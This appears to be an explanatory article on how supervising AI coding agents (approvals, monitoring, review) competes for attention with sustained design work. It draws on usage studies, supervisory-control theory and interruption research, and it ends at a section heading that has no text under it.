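# Supervising AI agents and sustained design work: how oversight competes for attention

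## What does supervising an AI agent involve?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a multi-step task with some independence. It can read files, run commands or send messages as well as write text, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. A person who delegates work to an agent still has to supervise it, which involves setting the task, approving some of its actions, answering its questions, noticing when the run goes wrong and judging the result. Many supervisors also have their own design work, which needs long stretches of thought, and supervision competes with it for the same hours.

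Software developers took up agents early, and most of the direct evidence comes from them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that outside customers ran on the company's models. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used agents and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did. Anthropic also reported, alongside a study of some 400,000 sessions, that users of its coding agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

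### Sessions, turns and approval requests

In a hypothetical example, an engineer is designing a billing system's data model, which defines what the system records about customers, prices, invoices and refunds, and how those records refer to one another. While she thinks, one of her two coding agents fixes bugs in the existing billing code and the other writes tests for it.

She has a session open with each agent. A session is one continuous piece of work between a person and an agent, and it consists of turns. A turn starts when she sends a message and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when she interrupts it. Anthropic times turns this way, and Jellyfish Research, which studies usage records from the same product, also treats human input as the boundary.

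In an approval request, the agent pauses to ask permission for an action, such as running a command. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. Wu and colleagues distinguish this decision from code review. A reviewer judges a finished change that she can reread, while someone answering an approval request, often in the middle of something else, has to predict the effects of an action that has not happened yet and may never show up in the code.

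### Sheridan's account of supervisory control

Engineers studied this kind of work long before language models. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called it supervisory control. A person starts a computer, watches it and adjusts it now and then, while the computer controls an aircraft, a power station or a robot from moment to moment. In February 1983, a workshop he chaired for the US Committee on Human Factors divided the supervisor's work into five functions.

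- Planning: deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop.
- Instructing: turning the plan into something the computer can run.
- Monitoring: watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments while it continues.
- Intervening: breaking into the loop to stop one task and start another, or to take over by hand.
- Learning: drawing from experience whatever will improve the next plan.

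These functions feed back into one another at different speeds. A small adjustment during monitoring shows its effect almost at once. An intervention takes longer to send the supervisor back to instructing, and lessons take the longest to reach the next plan.

The committee described the supervisor's behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor", and stressed that one supervisor can serve many automatic subsystems. Both points apply to the engineer. Her hands are free while an agent runs, so she can start a second one or turn to the data model, but the runs will still need her judgement at intervals. How often she checks on them depends on trust. According to the committee, an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whether or not that impression is right. An operator who distrusts the system spends extra time checking it,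 and past some point would rather do the job alone.

Sheridan's short, undated statement *Automation* lists six functions instead of five, adding diagnosing problems between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis may well be most of the work for the engineer whose bug-fixing agent has gone quiet, since she has to reconstruct what the agent tried before she can tell it anything useful.

### Seven stages for coding agents

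The machines Sheridan described mostly carried out goals and instructions that people had specified, whereas a coding agent works out for itself how to do a task. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, asked whether Sheridan's account still fits and rebuilt it from observation.

The researchers watched 19 experienced developers in individual Zoom sessions of about 90 minutes. Each developer spent roughly 40 minutes on a task from their own projects, using their usual agents and thinking aloud. The researchers then introduced Sheridan's framework and asked each developer to draw a diagram of how they supervise. The team built a draft from the first eight sessions and checked it against each of the next eleven, dropping one stage and adding one loop. Seven stages remained: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets.

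In the Plan step, the engineer using the bug-fixing agent writes down what the fix must achieve, what counts as done and what the agent must leave alone. She may revise this several times, perhaps with an agent criticising the draft. Sheridan's separate instructing step mostly disappears, because a plan in ordinary language already works as an instruction.

Then the agent runs, and she either monitors or waits. Monitoring means reading its reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear, and sometimes sending a correction without stopping it. Waiting means leaving it alone. While waiting, one participant planned the next piece of work for an agent, and another did other work or watched YouTube. Participants insisted that waiting differed from monitoring, and they moved between the two within a single run. Waiting is the stage most relevant to design time because it is the only one of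 the seven in which the person can turn to something unrelated.

Review begins when the run ends. The engineer reads the changes, runs tests and tries the feature, usually in more than one pass, looking for gaps between what she meant and what she got. If she finds one, she can Teach, which here means sending a follow-up prompt, or make a Manual Fix. After a prompt, the agent runs again while she monitors or waits, and then she reviews the result. After a Manual Fix, she goes straight back to Review. If she spots a fundamental problem while monitoring, she returns to Plan. Update Assets is an optional step in which she records a lesson in an instruction file or the project's documentation to guide the next plan. This is Sheridan's learning, except that the agent can use the recorded lesson too.

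The loops matter more for her attention than the list of stages. Each round of Teach leads to another run and another review, so she may have to review one small bug fix several times.

Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit threads (12,912 comments) written around mid-2026 on three developer forums. Three demands came up repeatedly across the stages.

The most persistent challenge was keeping the agent's work in line with what the developer intended. Agents changed the criteria midway, widened the task or got stuck, and a long series of corrections could itself cause drift as an agent built on its own earlier assumptions. Developers also had to enforce quality, since code that worked could still be repetitive or overly defensive, and to keep understanding a system they were no longer writing themselves. To cope, they put more effort into planning, had other agents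 do some of the monitoring and reviewing, and turned repeated corrections into files and automatic checks.

In a random sample of 30 threads, the team marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 366 were about review, 204 about planning, 74 about waiting and 73 about monitoring. These counts measure how often people wrote about each activity, not how much working time it took, and they come from threads the team chose because they were rich in such passages.

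The framework is a good description, and its limits are reported fairly openly. Forty minutes is a short time to observe a development project. Participants also drew their own stages just after seeing Sheridan's, which may have influenced the drawings. The study did not test which way of supervising works better, so the idea that heavier planning leads to quieter runs rests, for now, on developers' reports.

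### Five kinds of call on attention

The seven stages classify what a supervisor does. They are less helpful for showing what interrupts her work on the data model, and they include no separate stage for an agent that stops mid-run to ask for something. The calls on her attention fall into five kinds when sorted by cause.

| Kind of call | In the billing example | The agent meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
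| Approval request | The bug-fixing agent asks to run a script that alters the test database | Waits |
| Clarifying question | The test-writing agent asks whether a refunded invoice still counts as paid | Waits |
| Error or stall | The test database will not start, and the agent repeats the same command | Stops, or runs without progress |
| Finished work awaiting review | The refund fix is done, with changes in six files | Idle until she reviews it |
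| Unprompted check | The engineer looks in because nothing has appeared for ten minutes | Carries on |

Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the causes of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions in Claude Code. When the agent stopped itself, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and seek approval or confirmation (11%). The 11% figure probably leaves out many routine permission prompts, since a prompt that the user grants doesn't necessarily end the turn. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. These results rely on a model's classifications and cover only one product.

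The agent's requests for the engineer's attention vary widely in the work they require. She can approve a familiar command in seconds, but reviewing six changed files may take her longer than the agent spent changing them. The question about refunded invoices is different because it concerns the data model itself, and she might even welcome it.

Unprompted checks are the hardest to count because a glance that leads to no message leaves little trace in usage records, so researchers have to observe people or ask them. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, conducted in August and September 2026, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), while only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Watching for misunderstanding is more demanding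 than watching for dangerous commands because the supervisor has to keep the purpose of the task in mind.

### Design work and the maker's schedule

Design work means deciding what parts a thing has, how they relate and what trade-offs to make between them. In the billing system, one such decision is whether an invoice line should store the price the customer agreed to or point to the current price in the catalogue. Pointing is tidier, but old invoices must not change when catalogue prices do. Storing the price solves that but raises other questions, such as what happens when a customer switches plans mid-month, how a partial refund refers to the line, and which tax rate applied on the day.

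Each design decision rules out options elsewhere, and the engineer may notice a conflict between two requirements only when she has both in mind. She can write some of this down, but a half-formed alternative is hard to put on paper before she knows whether it holds together. Design therefore relies on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Loading that store takes time, so an interruption can delay her by more than the minutes it lasts.

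Design and supervision overlap. In the threads that Park and colleagues read, one developer came out of planning with a clear picture of the architecture and the technical decisions still to make, and another kept tricky architectural decisions away from the agent. If the engineer later has an agent build her data model, writing the plan for it will itself be design work, so a study that counts all planning as supervision will undercount design.

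These two kinds of work conflicted before AI agents existed. Paul Graham's *Maker's Schedule, Manager's Schedule* (2009) describes managers as dividing the day into hours and, by default, changing tasks every hour. Makers, such as programmers and writers, need units of at least half a day because an hour is barely enough to get started. A single meeting can ruin a maker's afternoon by splitting it into two pieces, each too small for anything hard. Graham also found that knowing his afternoon would be broken up made him slightly less likely to start something ambitious in the morning. To limit these interruptions, he scheduled his appointments at the end of his working day.

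Graham's essay draws on his experience with meetings and includes no measurements. It describes the problems that arise when a manager imposes one schedule on someone who works by the other. The engineer with two agents is in both positions. The agents' interruptions are mostly shorter than a meeting, but they are unscheduled, so she cannot plan her morning around them.

### Two rival expectations

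One expectation is that delegating bug fixes and tests to agents gives engineers more time for design work, such as the data model. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload. Some of the Reddit developers described well-planned runs that went on for days without interruption, although one of the benefits they named, free time to manage other agents, is not design work.

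The competing expectation is that supervision breaks up the time needed for design. In the same survey, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and demanding supervision.

There is no contradiction in that. Suppose that bug fixes and tests used to fill four hours of the engineer's eight-hour day, and that supervising the agents takes only one, so she gains three hours. If supervision comes as thirty two-minute interruptions spread evenly over the day, the stretches between them last about 14 minutes each. She has a whole morning for the data model if it comes in two half-hour blocks, at noon and at five. Deciding between the two expectations therefore requires knowing not only how many hours are saved, but also how long the remaining stretches are and whether people spend them on design.

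## How often do agents need a person's attention?

The length of those stretches depends partly on how often agents need a person's attention. Much of the direct evidence comes from Anthropic, whose software logs when an agent starts, stops and asks for something. The company has released the February 2026 study of Claude Code users and an October 2026 report on its own staff. The relevant figures in both measure the agent rather than the person, so the first doesn't show that an agent needs someone every 45 seconds, and the second doesn't show that agents spend four fifths of their time waiting for people who can't keep up.

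### How long an agent runs between messages

In Anthropic's February study, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. It stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that the user base, which doubled between January and mid-February, brought in different kinds of session, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

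Runs of that length are rare. A developer who sends an agent 100 messages a day would see one about every two working weeks.

The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. The company infers that growing trust, bigger tasks and product improvements all contributed. Turn length is an imprecise measure of independence. Faster models and agents that split work among several helper agents shorten turns, while more ambitious tasks lengthen them.

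The median of 45 seconds covers only the time the agent spends working. It leaves out the time when the user is reading the answer, thinking, typing a reply or away. Turns of that length would end 80 times an hour only if the user replied instantly. If the engineer with the billing system takes three minutes on average to respond, her agent's turns end 16 times an hour.

Many of those endings won't interrupt her either. Suppose she asks the agent which file calculates tax, reads the answer 20 seconds later and asks a follow-up question. She has been doing one thing across two short turns. A turn's end interrupts her only if she has moved on to something else, and the turn's length doesn't show whether she has.

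The median also gives a two-second turn the same weight as a two-hour one. If an agent takes nine turns of 45 seconds and one of 45 minutes, the median is 45 seconds, but the long turn accounts for 87% of the agent's working time. If she made progress on the data model that day, she probably made it during that turn.

Turn length can understate how often the agent needed her attention as well as overstate it. A 45-minute turn may have passed without interruption or included ten approval requests that she granted.

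### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Claude Code lets users turn off manual approval so that the agent acts without asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. This suggests that they had not simply stopped paying attention.

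The two trends are consistent because a new user who approves every action can refuse a bad command before it runs, and so rarely needs to interrupt. Users who approve all actions in advance can stop a mistake only by interrupting the agent, so they watch for trouble instead of checking each step.

Monitoring an agent instead of approving each action may suit someone who is designing at the same time. She can choose when to check on the agent and when to step in, whereas approval requests arrive whenever the agent reaches them. This works only if she does check. Anthropic interprets experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign that they are monitoring actively, but also suggests that they take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The product's default of manual approval contributes as well.

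Selection may explain some of the pattern. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start, and ordinary users may not end up working the same way.

The rates are also per turn, so for someone with 40 turns in a day, an increase from 5% to 9% means going from two interruptions to between three and four. Even the experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, and they still kept some manual approval in about half or more of their sessions.

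Outside Claude Code, Anthropic can see individual actions by its customers' agents but cannot link them into sessions. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of these actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Part of the difference is probably because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Both figures are upper bounds because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected a person where there was none. They also include any human involvement, whether or not the agent asked for it.

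### When the agent stops to ask

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew with the complexity of the task. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Better agents may not ask fewer questions, because people tend to give them harder work, which brings more questions.

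The agent's second most common reason for stopping, after offering a choice between approaches, was to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). In the billing example, the agent might ask the engineer to run a failing invoice import and report the error.

She could avoid some of these stops more easily than others. She can supply any credentials the agent will need before the run starts, and an agent with access to the test system could often collect the results itself. Missing credentials and missing results together account for a third of the stops. Stops to choose between approaches are harder to avoid, because the choice is often a small design decision that she may not want the agent to make. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that the numbers may partly reflect features such as Plan Mode, a setting in which Claude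 proposes a plan before changing anything.

Between August and December 2025, human interventions among Anthropic's own employees fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is the best evidence in the study that an agent can do more with less help. But the employees may not have intervened less each day, because that also depends on how many sessions they ran. Two sessions at the old rate would require about 11 interventions, and four at the new rate about 13.

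Anthropic concludes that people supervise more closely than the models require. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the contrast is less dramatic than it looks. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, and an agent may do the same task much faster. METR's tests also have no real consequences, while a user who stops an agent from altering a live billing system has good reason to be cautious. We can't tell from the gap between the two numbers how much of the supervision was unnecessary.

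### Anthropic's record of its own staff

The October report, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), follows people who use agents far more heavily. It draws on employment records, usage logs, output measures and staff surveys. It also includes interviews with 17 employees, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

Agents now work many more hours there than people do. In March 2026 their hours passed the employees' for the first time, counting both agents that run on their own and interactive agents, which an employee directs. By August, interactive agents alone worked 6 hours for every human hour, and 19 in the research organisations. These ratios measure how much agents work, not how often they need a person's attention. Six agent hours could come from one agent that ran all afternoon and asked a single question, or from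 six agents that each needed an answer every ten minutes.

Agents in interactive sessions spend most of their time waiting for a person. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. The title quotes an employee's description of the job. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* gives about the same share and specifies that it applies to interactive sessions.

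Employees also began to use agents to manage other agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists some examples from the report: staff built an agent to sort requests from other agents, wrote specifications for multi-agent runs, gave agents performance reviews and had one agent review another's output. The infrastructure group had the highest share of meta-work, at 29%.

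The 22% is the share of sessions whose purpose was managing agents, not the share of the working day spent on supervision. A session in which the engineer answers a dozen questions about a refund bug would presumably count as coding, so the figure leaves out much ordinary supervision. But some of the work it includes may save attention later, as the request-sorting agent should, and writing a specification can be design work.

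Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 survey, 27% of employees said Claude had made them more productive, and another 20% said their job had shifted from doing tasks to managing Claudes.

Press accounts differ on how long employees would need to read everything their agents produce. According to Infobae, non-technical staff would need a little more than half a working day each week. Wilmers and colleagues write that it would take half the work week, about five times as long.

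The departmental figures support the longer estimate. Hochstein gives 12 hours a week for marketing and communications, 26 for legal, policy and trust, and 43 for finance and accounting. Even the lowest of these is three times as long as half a working day. The figure for engineering and research is 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week.

To estimate those hours, the researchers took the average number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model produces, counted each as three quarters of a word, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words per minute. At that speed, 424 hours corresponds to more than six million words. Nobody reads or needs to read all of that, and checking a contract or a piece of code takes longer than reading prose. The estimate is useful mainly because it shows that engineers at Anthropic cannot be supervising their agents by reading everything.

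### Are people the bottleneck?

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now "the bottleneck for agent output", meaning that agents would produce more if people could give them more attention. The 80% figure, which seems to show fast machines waiting for slow people, is weaker evidence for this than it appears.

Elapsed time includes the hours when the person is away. Suppose the engineer opens a session at nine in the morning, and over an eight-hour day the agent works for three hours and waits for five, a waiting share of 63%. If she leaves the session open until nine the next morning, the share rises to 88%, although she was asleep for much of the added time. Unless the researchers close a session after some period of silence, nights, weekends and meetings all count as waiting for human input. The median employee at Anthropic spends 20% more time in meetings than a year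 ago. A finished session that somebody forgot to close would also count, although the agent no longer needs any input.

Judging by the report's own numbers, this effect may be large. If the 6-to-1 ratio counts only the hours in which agents were working, and working time makes up a fifth of session time, then each hour of human work goes with 30 hours of open sessions. Over a 40-hour week, that is 1,200 session hours, or either 30 sessions open at once during office hours or about seven open day and night. The second seems more likely for a typical employee. This estimate is rough, since one session can contain several agents working in parallel and a few very heavy users can pull up the average. Still, it suggests that much of the waiting happens when nobody is at the desk.

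A deeper problem is that an agent's waiting time and a person's interruptions can move in opposite directions. Suppose the engineer works from nine until noon with the same two agents. If she closes their windows to work on the data model and both agents reach a question after ten minutes, they wait for 94% of the morning and never interrupt her. If instead one agent or the other interrupts her with a question every five minutes and she answers within 20 seconds, the agents wait for about 3% of the morning, but she is interrupted 36 times.

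Judged by how much agents waited, the second morning went very well. But a high waiting share may mean either that people are overwhelmed or that they are ignoring their agents to think. Telling these apart would require a record of what the person was doing when the agent stopped.

An idle agent isn't necessarily a loss, either. Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An office printer is idle for most of the day, but that is no reason to print more. Keeping agents busy is worthwhile if the extra output is valuable. According to Infobae, Anthropic said that more code does not guarantee better quality or a greater effect on the business, though it had seen no sign of quality falling.

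The case for a bottleneck is stronger when it rests on employees' experience. Employees describe competing demands from their agents, cannot read the output, and have built tools to sort the requests. This points to a shortage of attention among heavy users, but it is uncertain how far it applies elsewhere. Anthropic sells the agents and earns more when they run more, and one employee told the researchers of feeling constant pressure to use Claude for everything. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that the company could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. It could also be an outlier whose staff tolerate more agent management than other firms would pay for.

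Jellyfish Research provides an outside check, but only on the same product. It combines usage records from Claude Code with productivity measures from GitHub, where many developers store and review code. It examines independence through the longest turns and supervision through whole sessions, because the productivity measures correspond better to sessions. Having separate analysts and data helps guard against a company reading its own logs too favorably, but it can't show whether another maker's agent, with different defaults and habits of asking for input, would need a person's attention as often.

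### The calls that leave no record

Usage records capture clarifying questions best of the five kinds of call, because the agent has to stop and write each one. They capture approval requests only partly. Anthropic reports how many sessions ran with full automatic approval and how many stops were for permission, but not how many prompts a person answered per hour or how long they looked at each. A stall shows up in the records when the person notices it and interrupts, but a stall they miss can look as if the agent is still working.

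The log records when an agent finishes its work, but a person may then review that work outside the session, in an editor, in a browser or in conversation with a colleague. A ten-second glance and an hour of careful reading can both appear in the log as a gap before the next message.

Even a better count would need to weigh how much each request for attention matters. One engineer in the October report compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger. Logs that count stops have a similar problem, because they count a question about file names the same as a question about how refunds work.

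Neither Anthropic study counts unprompted checks. Following individuals through a day might help, but large samples of sessions are poorly suited to that. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions covered about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each. Even a complete log would not distinguish an engineer who looks at the agent's window every few minutes for an hour without typing from a colleague who spends that hour on her data model.

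## What does an interruption cost someone doing complex work?

How much an interruption disrupts the engineer's work depends largely on what happens in her head after it ends, which no usage log records. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied this in laboratories and offices for decades. None of the studies in this section used AI agents; the interruptions came from telephones, chat messages, colleagues and experimenters. Applying their results to agents therefore needs justification, and some results transfer better than others.

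### How a suspended goal fades

Suppose an approval request appears while the engineer is working out whether a partial refund can refer to an invoice line whose price has since changed. She reads the agent's command, approves it and goes back to her work. Resumption lag is the time between her return and her first useful action on the data model. She may spend it rereading her notes or trying to remember what she was about to check.

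Some older models of thinking predicted no such lag. They kept goals in a stack, like a pile of plates from which a person always takes the top one. *Interrupting Problem Solving* explains that a suspended goal in these models is always available immediately and without error. In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) dropped the stack and treated a goal as an ordinary memory that fades and competes with other memories.

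In their theory every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal at any moment directs what the person does. Activation follows a simple formula:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the goal's activation, n is the number of times the person has called it to mind, and T is the time in seconds since she formed it. Suppose the engineer calls a goal to mind 20 times in its first two seconds, which fits Altmann and Trafton's assumption that one retrieval can occur every tenth of a second. The goal's activation is then about 2.65. If she thinks only of other things after that, it drops to 0.93 after a minute and to −0.20 after ten. More than half of that loss comes in the first minute, so a ten-minute interruption weakens the goal more than a one-minute interruption does, but far less than ten times as much.

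Fading matters more because other goals are active too. To deal with the agent, she has to form new goals, such as working out what the script does, and a new goal that she strengthens for two seconds also starts at 2.65. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competitor the interference level. While the refund goal is below that level, she is more likely to think of the script. The theory also implies a trade-off for supervision. If she concentrates on the agent's request for longer, she remembers it more reliably, but it interferes more when she goes back to her design.

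The old goal keeps fading as she waits, so she needs a cue to bring it back. A cue is anything that raises the activation of a goal she associates with it. The association forms only if she has the cue and the goal in mind together before she turns away, and the cue works best if it is linked to few other goals. A diagram of the whole billing system is a weak cue because she associates it with every open question she has. A note next to the invoice line that reads "partial refund: which price?" is much better, provided she writes it before she answers the agent.

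Trafton (2003) tested whether that moment before the switch helps by giving one group of participants an eight-second warning before each interruption and another group no warning. The warned group prepared more and resumed the task faster, although the other group improved with practice. An approval request usually allows more than eight seconds, because the agent stays paused while the engineer writes her note. She loses that time to prepare if she answers every prompt immediately.

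Altmann and Trafton tested their theory on data from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solvers must constantly suspend goals because they can't move the largest disk until they have moved the others out of the way. But each goal is only a disk and a destination, the solver sets it aside for perhaps five to ten seconds, and the pegs remain in view. The engineer is keeping track of half-worked-out relations between prices, refunds, taxes and plan changes, and much of this isn't on any screen. The theory gives good reason to expect a longer lag for her, but it doesn't predict how long.

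### Attention residue

The switch may also make the engineer worse at judging the agent's request, if she is still thinking about refunds while she reads the command. Sophie Leroy, a professor of organisational behaviour, uses the term "attention residue" for thoughts about one task that persist and impair work on the next.

*Why is it so hard to do my work* (Leroy, 2009) reports two experiments, which found that people had difficulty moving their attention away from an unfinished task and then did worse on the next one. Finishing the first task was not enough to prevent this. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which participants worked on a word task and then appraised CVs. Those who had finished the word task under time pressure appraised the CVs better than those who hadn't finished it or had finished it without time pressure. They were also the most confident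 that they had fully completed the word task. Leroy attributes this to the sense of closure that a deadline gives people, which lets them move on.

Appraising a CV is a fair stand-in for judging an agent's work, since both require someone to read unfamiliar material and decide whether it is good enough. If the result carries over, an engineer who breaks off in the middle of a design problem will judge the agent's command less well than she would have done between problems. Measuring only her design time would miss this effect. She may also work less well on the design when she returns to it, because the agent's task is unfinished too. She has approved the command but doesn't know whether it worked.

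Leroy later worked with Theresa Glomb of the University of Minnesota on a remedy. According to the University of Washington's *Task interrupted* (2018), people find it easier to move on to a new task if they first make a brief plan for returning to the old one. Such a plan could free the engineer's attention for the agent's request and, by Altmann and Trafton's account, serve as a cue when she came back to her own work.

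### Faster work under more stress

In one well-known experiment, people seemed to work faster when they were interrupted. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager just back from holiday. Each answered three batches of 12 emails. They worked undisturbed on one batch, but during the others a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes, either with questions about human resources or with unrelated ones, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

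| Average result | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Words per email | 31.49 | 29.17 | 30.16 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.92 | 9.46 | 9.13 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.73 | 6.63 | 6.48 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.50 | 11.04 | 11.52 |

Participants spent about 10% less time on the emails when the supervisor interrupted them, without making more errors. But they reported more stress, frustration and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up for the time they will lose.

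The time saving is smaller than it looks. The measure leaves out the time spent on the interruptions, so participants may well have taken longer overall. They also wrote shorter emails, at least when the questions were related, which probably explains some of the saving.

The bigger problem is that the task was answering simple, unrelated emails. An email asking where to find information about internships, for example, needs only two or three sentences from a fact sheet. Someone who forgets what they were doing can start again from the text on the screen and loses very little. The experiment measured quality by counting errors such as misspellings and scoring politeness, neither of which would reveal that a person had forgotten a constraint. We can therefore learn little about work on data models from the 10% figure. The rise in stress is more worrying for agent users because it appeared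 after only about 20 minutes, and Mark and colleagues could not say whether it would fade or grow over a longer period.

Even that result is uncertain, because a working paper, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), contradicted both parts of it, reporting that interruptions made the task take longer and did not affect stress.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

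Gloria Mark's team measured an interval of about 23 minutes, but it wasn't the time people need to refocus after an interruption. Popular articles often claim that refocusing takes that long, and UC Irvine's notice of a *Forbes* article credits the claim to Mark, who led the email experiment.

She gave the number in Gallup's interview *Too many interruptions*, which The News & Advance dates to 2006. Her team had followed 36 office workers for three days each and timed everything they did. The workers resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and did about two other tasks in between. *Managing Currents of Work* (González and Mark, 2005) describes a field study of 36 workers in two companies, which is probably the source of the data.

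*No Task Left Behind* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reported a similar figure, 25 minutes and 26 seconds, for 24 workers at a technology and accounting services company. This is how long people stayed away from a task, including the interruption and whatever else they did before going back. It doesn't include any time they needed to refocus after they returned.

The study's other numbers support this reading. Before resuming, people worked in an average of 2.26 other "working spheres", meaning projects or tasks with their own purpose. They spent about 11 minutes in a sphere before switching or being interrupted. That adds up to about 25 minutes, so other work could account for the entire gap. The match is partly coincidental, because the 11-minute average leaves out personal breaks and some administrative work.

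The 25-minute average isn't typical either. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average. Because no absence can be shorter than zero minutes, a minority of very long ones must have pulled the average up. Some of these may have been lunch, which the researchers counted as personal work.

The claim has also become attached to the wrong study. NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) traced it to the 2008 email experiment and dismissed that paper as flimsy, but the experiment didn't measure how long people took to refocus. Its closest figure is 22.77 minutes, the time participants took to answer 12 emails without interruptions.

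In the field observations, interruptions still disrupted people's work. Some workers forgot what they had been doing and did something else until they remembered, and one said he often reran tests. Mark and colleagues point out that a cursor blinking after the last word can show someone where to continue, but newly opened windows can obscure even which document they were working in. An engineer who answers her agent and then reads her email, since she has stopped anyway, could easily be away for 23 minutes. In that case, she loses most of the time to what she does after answering the agent, and she has some control over that.

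These studies are less useful for judging very short interruptions. Mark told Gallup that people should be able to reorient themselves after an interruption of two minutes or less, and her team left such interruptions out of one of its calculations. That was an assumption rather than a finding, and many approval requests would be that short.

### Interrupted programmers

Programming resembles the engineer's work more than answering emails does. Chris Parnin's *Programmer Interrupted* summarises his study with Spencer Rugaber, which used records of 10,000 sessions by 86 programmers and a survey of 414 programmers. After returning from an interruption, programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code. Those who had stopped while editing a method, a named block of code, resumed within a minute only 10% of the time. In most sessions, programmers visited several places in the code before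 making their first edit.

The time before a first edit is much closer to resumption lag than the 23 minutes are, but not all of it is wasted. A programmer may be making progress while reading code, and even an uninterrupted one can think for ten minutes without typing. Many of the sessions also probably began after a meeting, lunch or a night's sleep. So 10 to 15 minutes looks too long as a general estimate for a 20-second approval. A hard design problem could be an exception, because an engineer whose data model is mainly in her head has less to rebuild context from than a programmer who can reread code.

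Some of the programmers' remedies work poorly alongside agents. Parnin found that people sometimes left a deliberate compile error in their code to force themselves to notice where they had stopped. An agent working on the same files might correct the error and remove the reminder.

An experiment can separate the effect of an interruption from the reasons people stopped, which records of this kind can't. In *Breaking the Flow* (Ma, Huang and Leach, 2024), researchers interrupted twenty participants in six different ways, in person and on screen, while they wrote code, worked out what existing code did and reviewed code. According to stdlib's summary in *RDEL #75*, interruptions did more harm when they were urgent or came from someone with authority. Participants found in-person interruptions more stressful than on-screen ones, but their bodies showed less stress during the in-person ones.

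If that holds for agents, an on-screen approval request should be among the milder interruptions, because it carries no authority and is seldom urgent. Since felt and bodily stress didn't match, an engineer's own view of which interruptions tire her shouldn't be relied on entirely. But the experiment is best treated as a source of hypotheses. Twenty people is a small sample for comparing six kinds of interruption across three tasks, and the paper's reception was mixed. It won an award at a leading software engineering conference, but The Shape of Code's *A paper to forget about* (2024) called its results vacuous, though impressive for an undergraduate's work.

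ShiftMag's *Do not Interrupt Developers, Study Says* credits the study with showing that developers need 10 to 15 minutes to return to editing code, but that figure matches Parnin's much older result and probably comes from there.

### Timing and breakpoints

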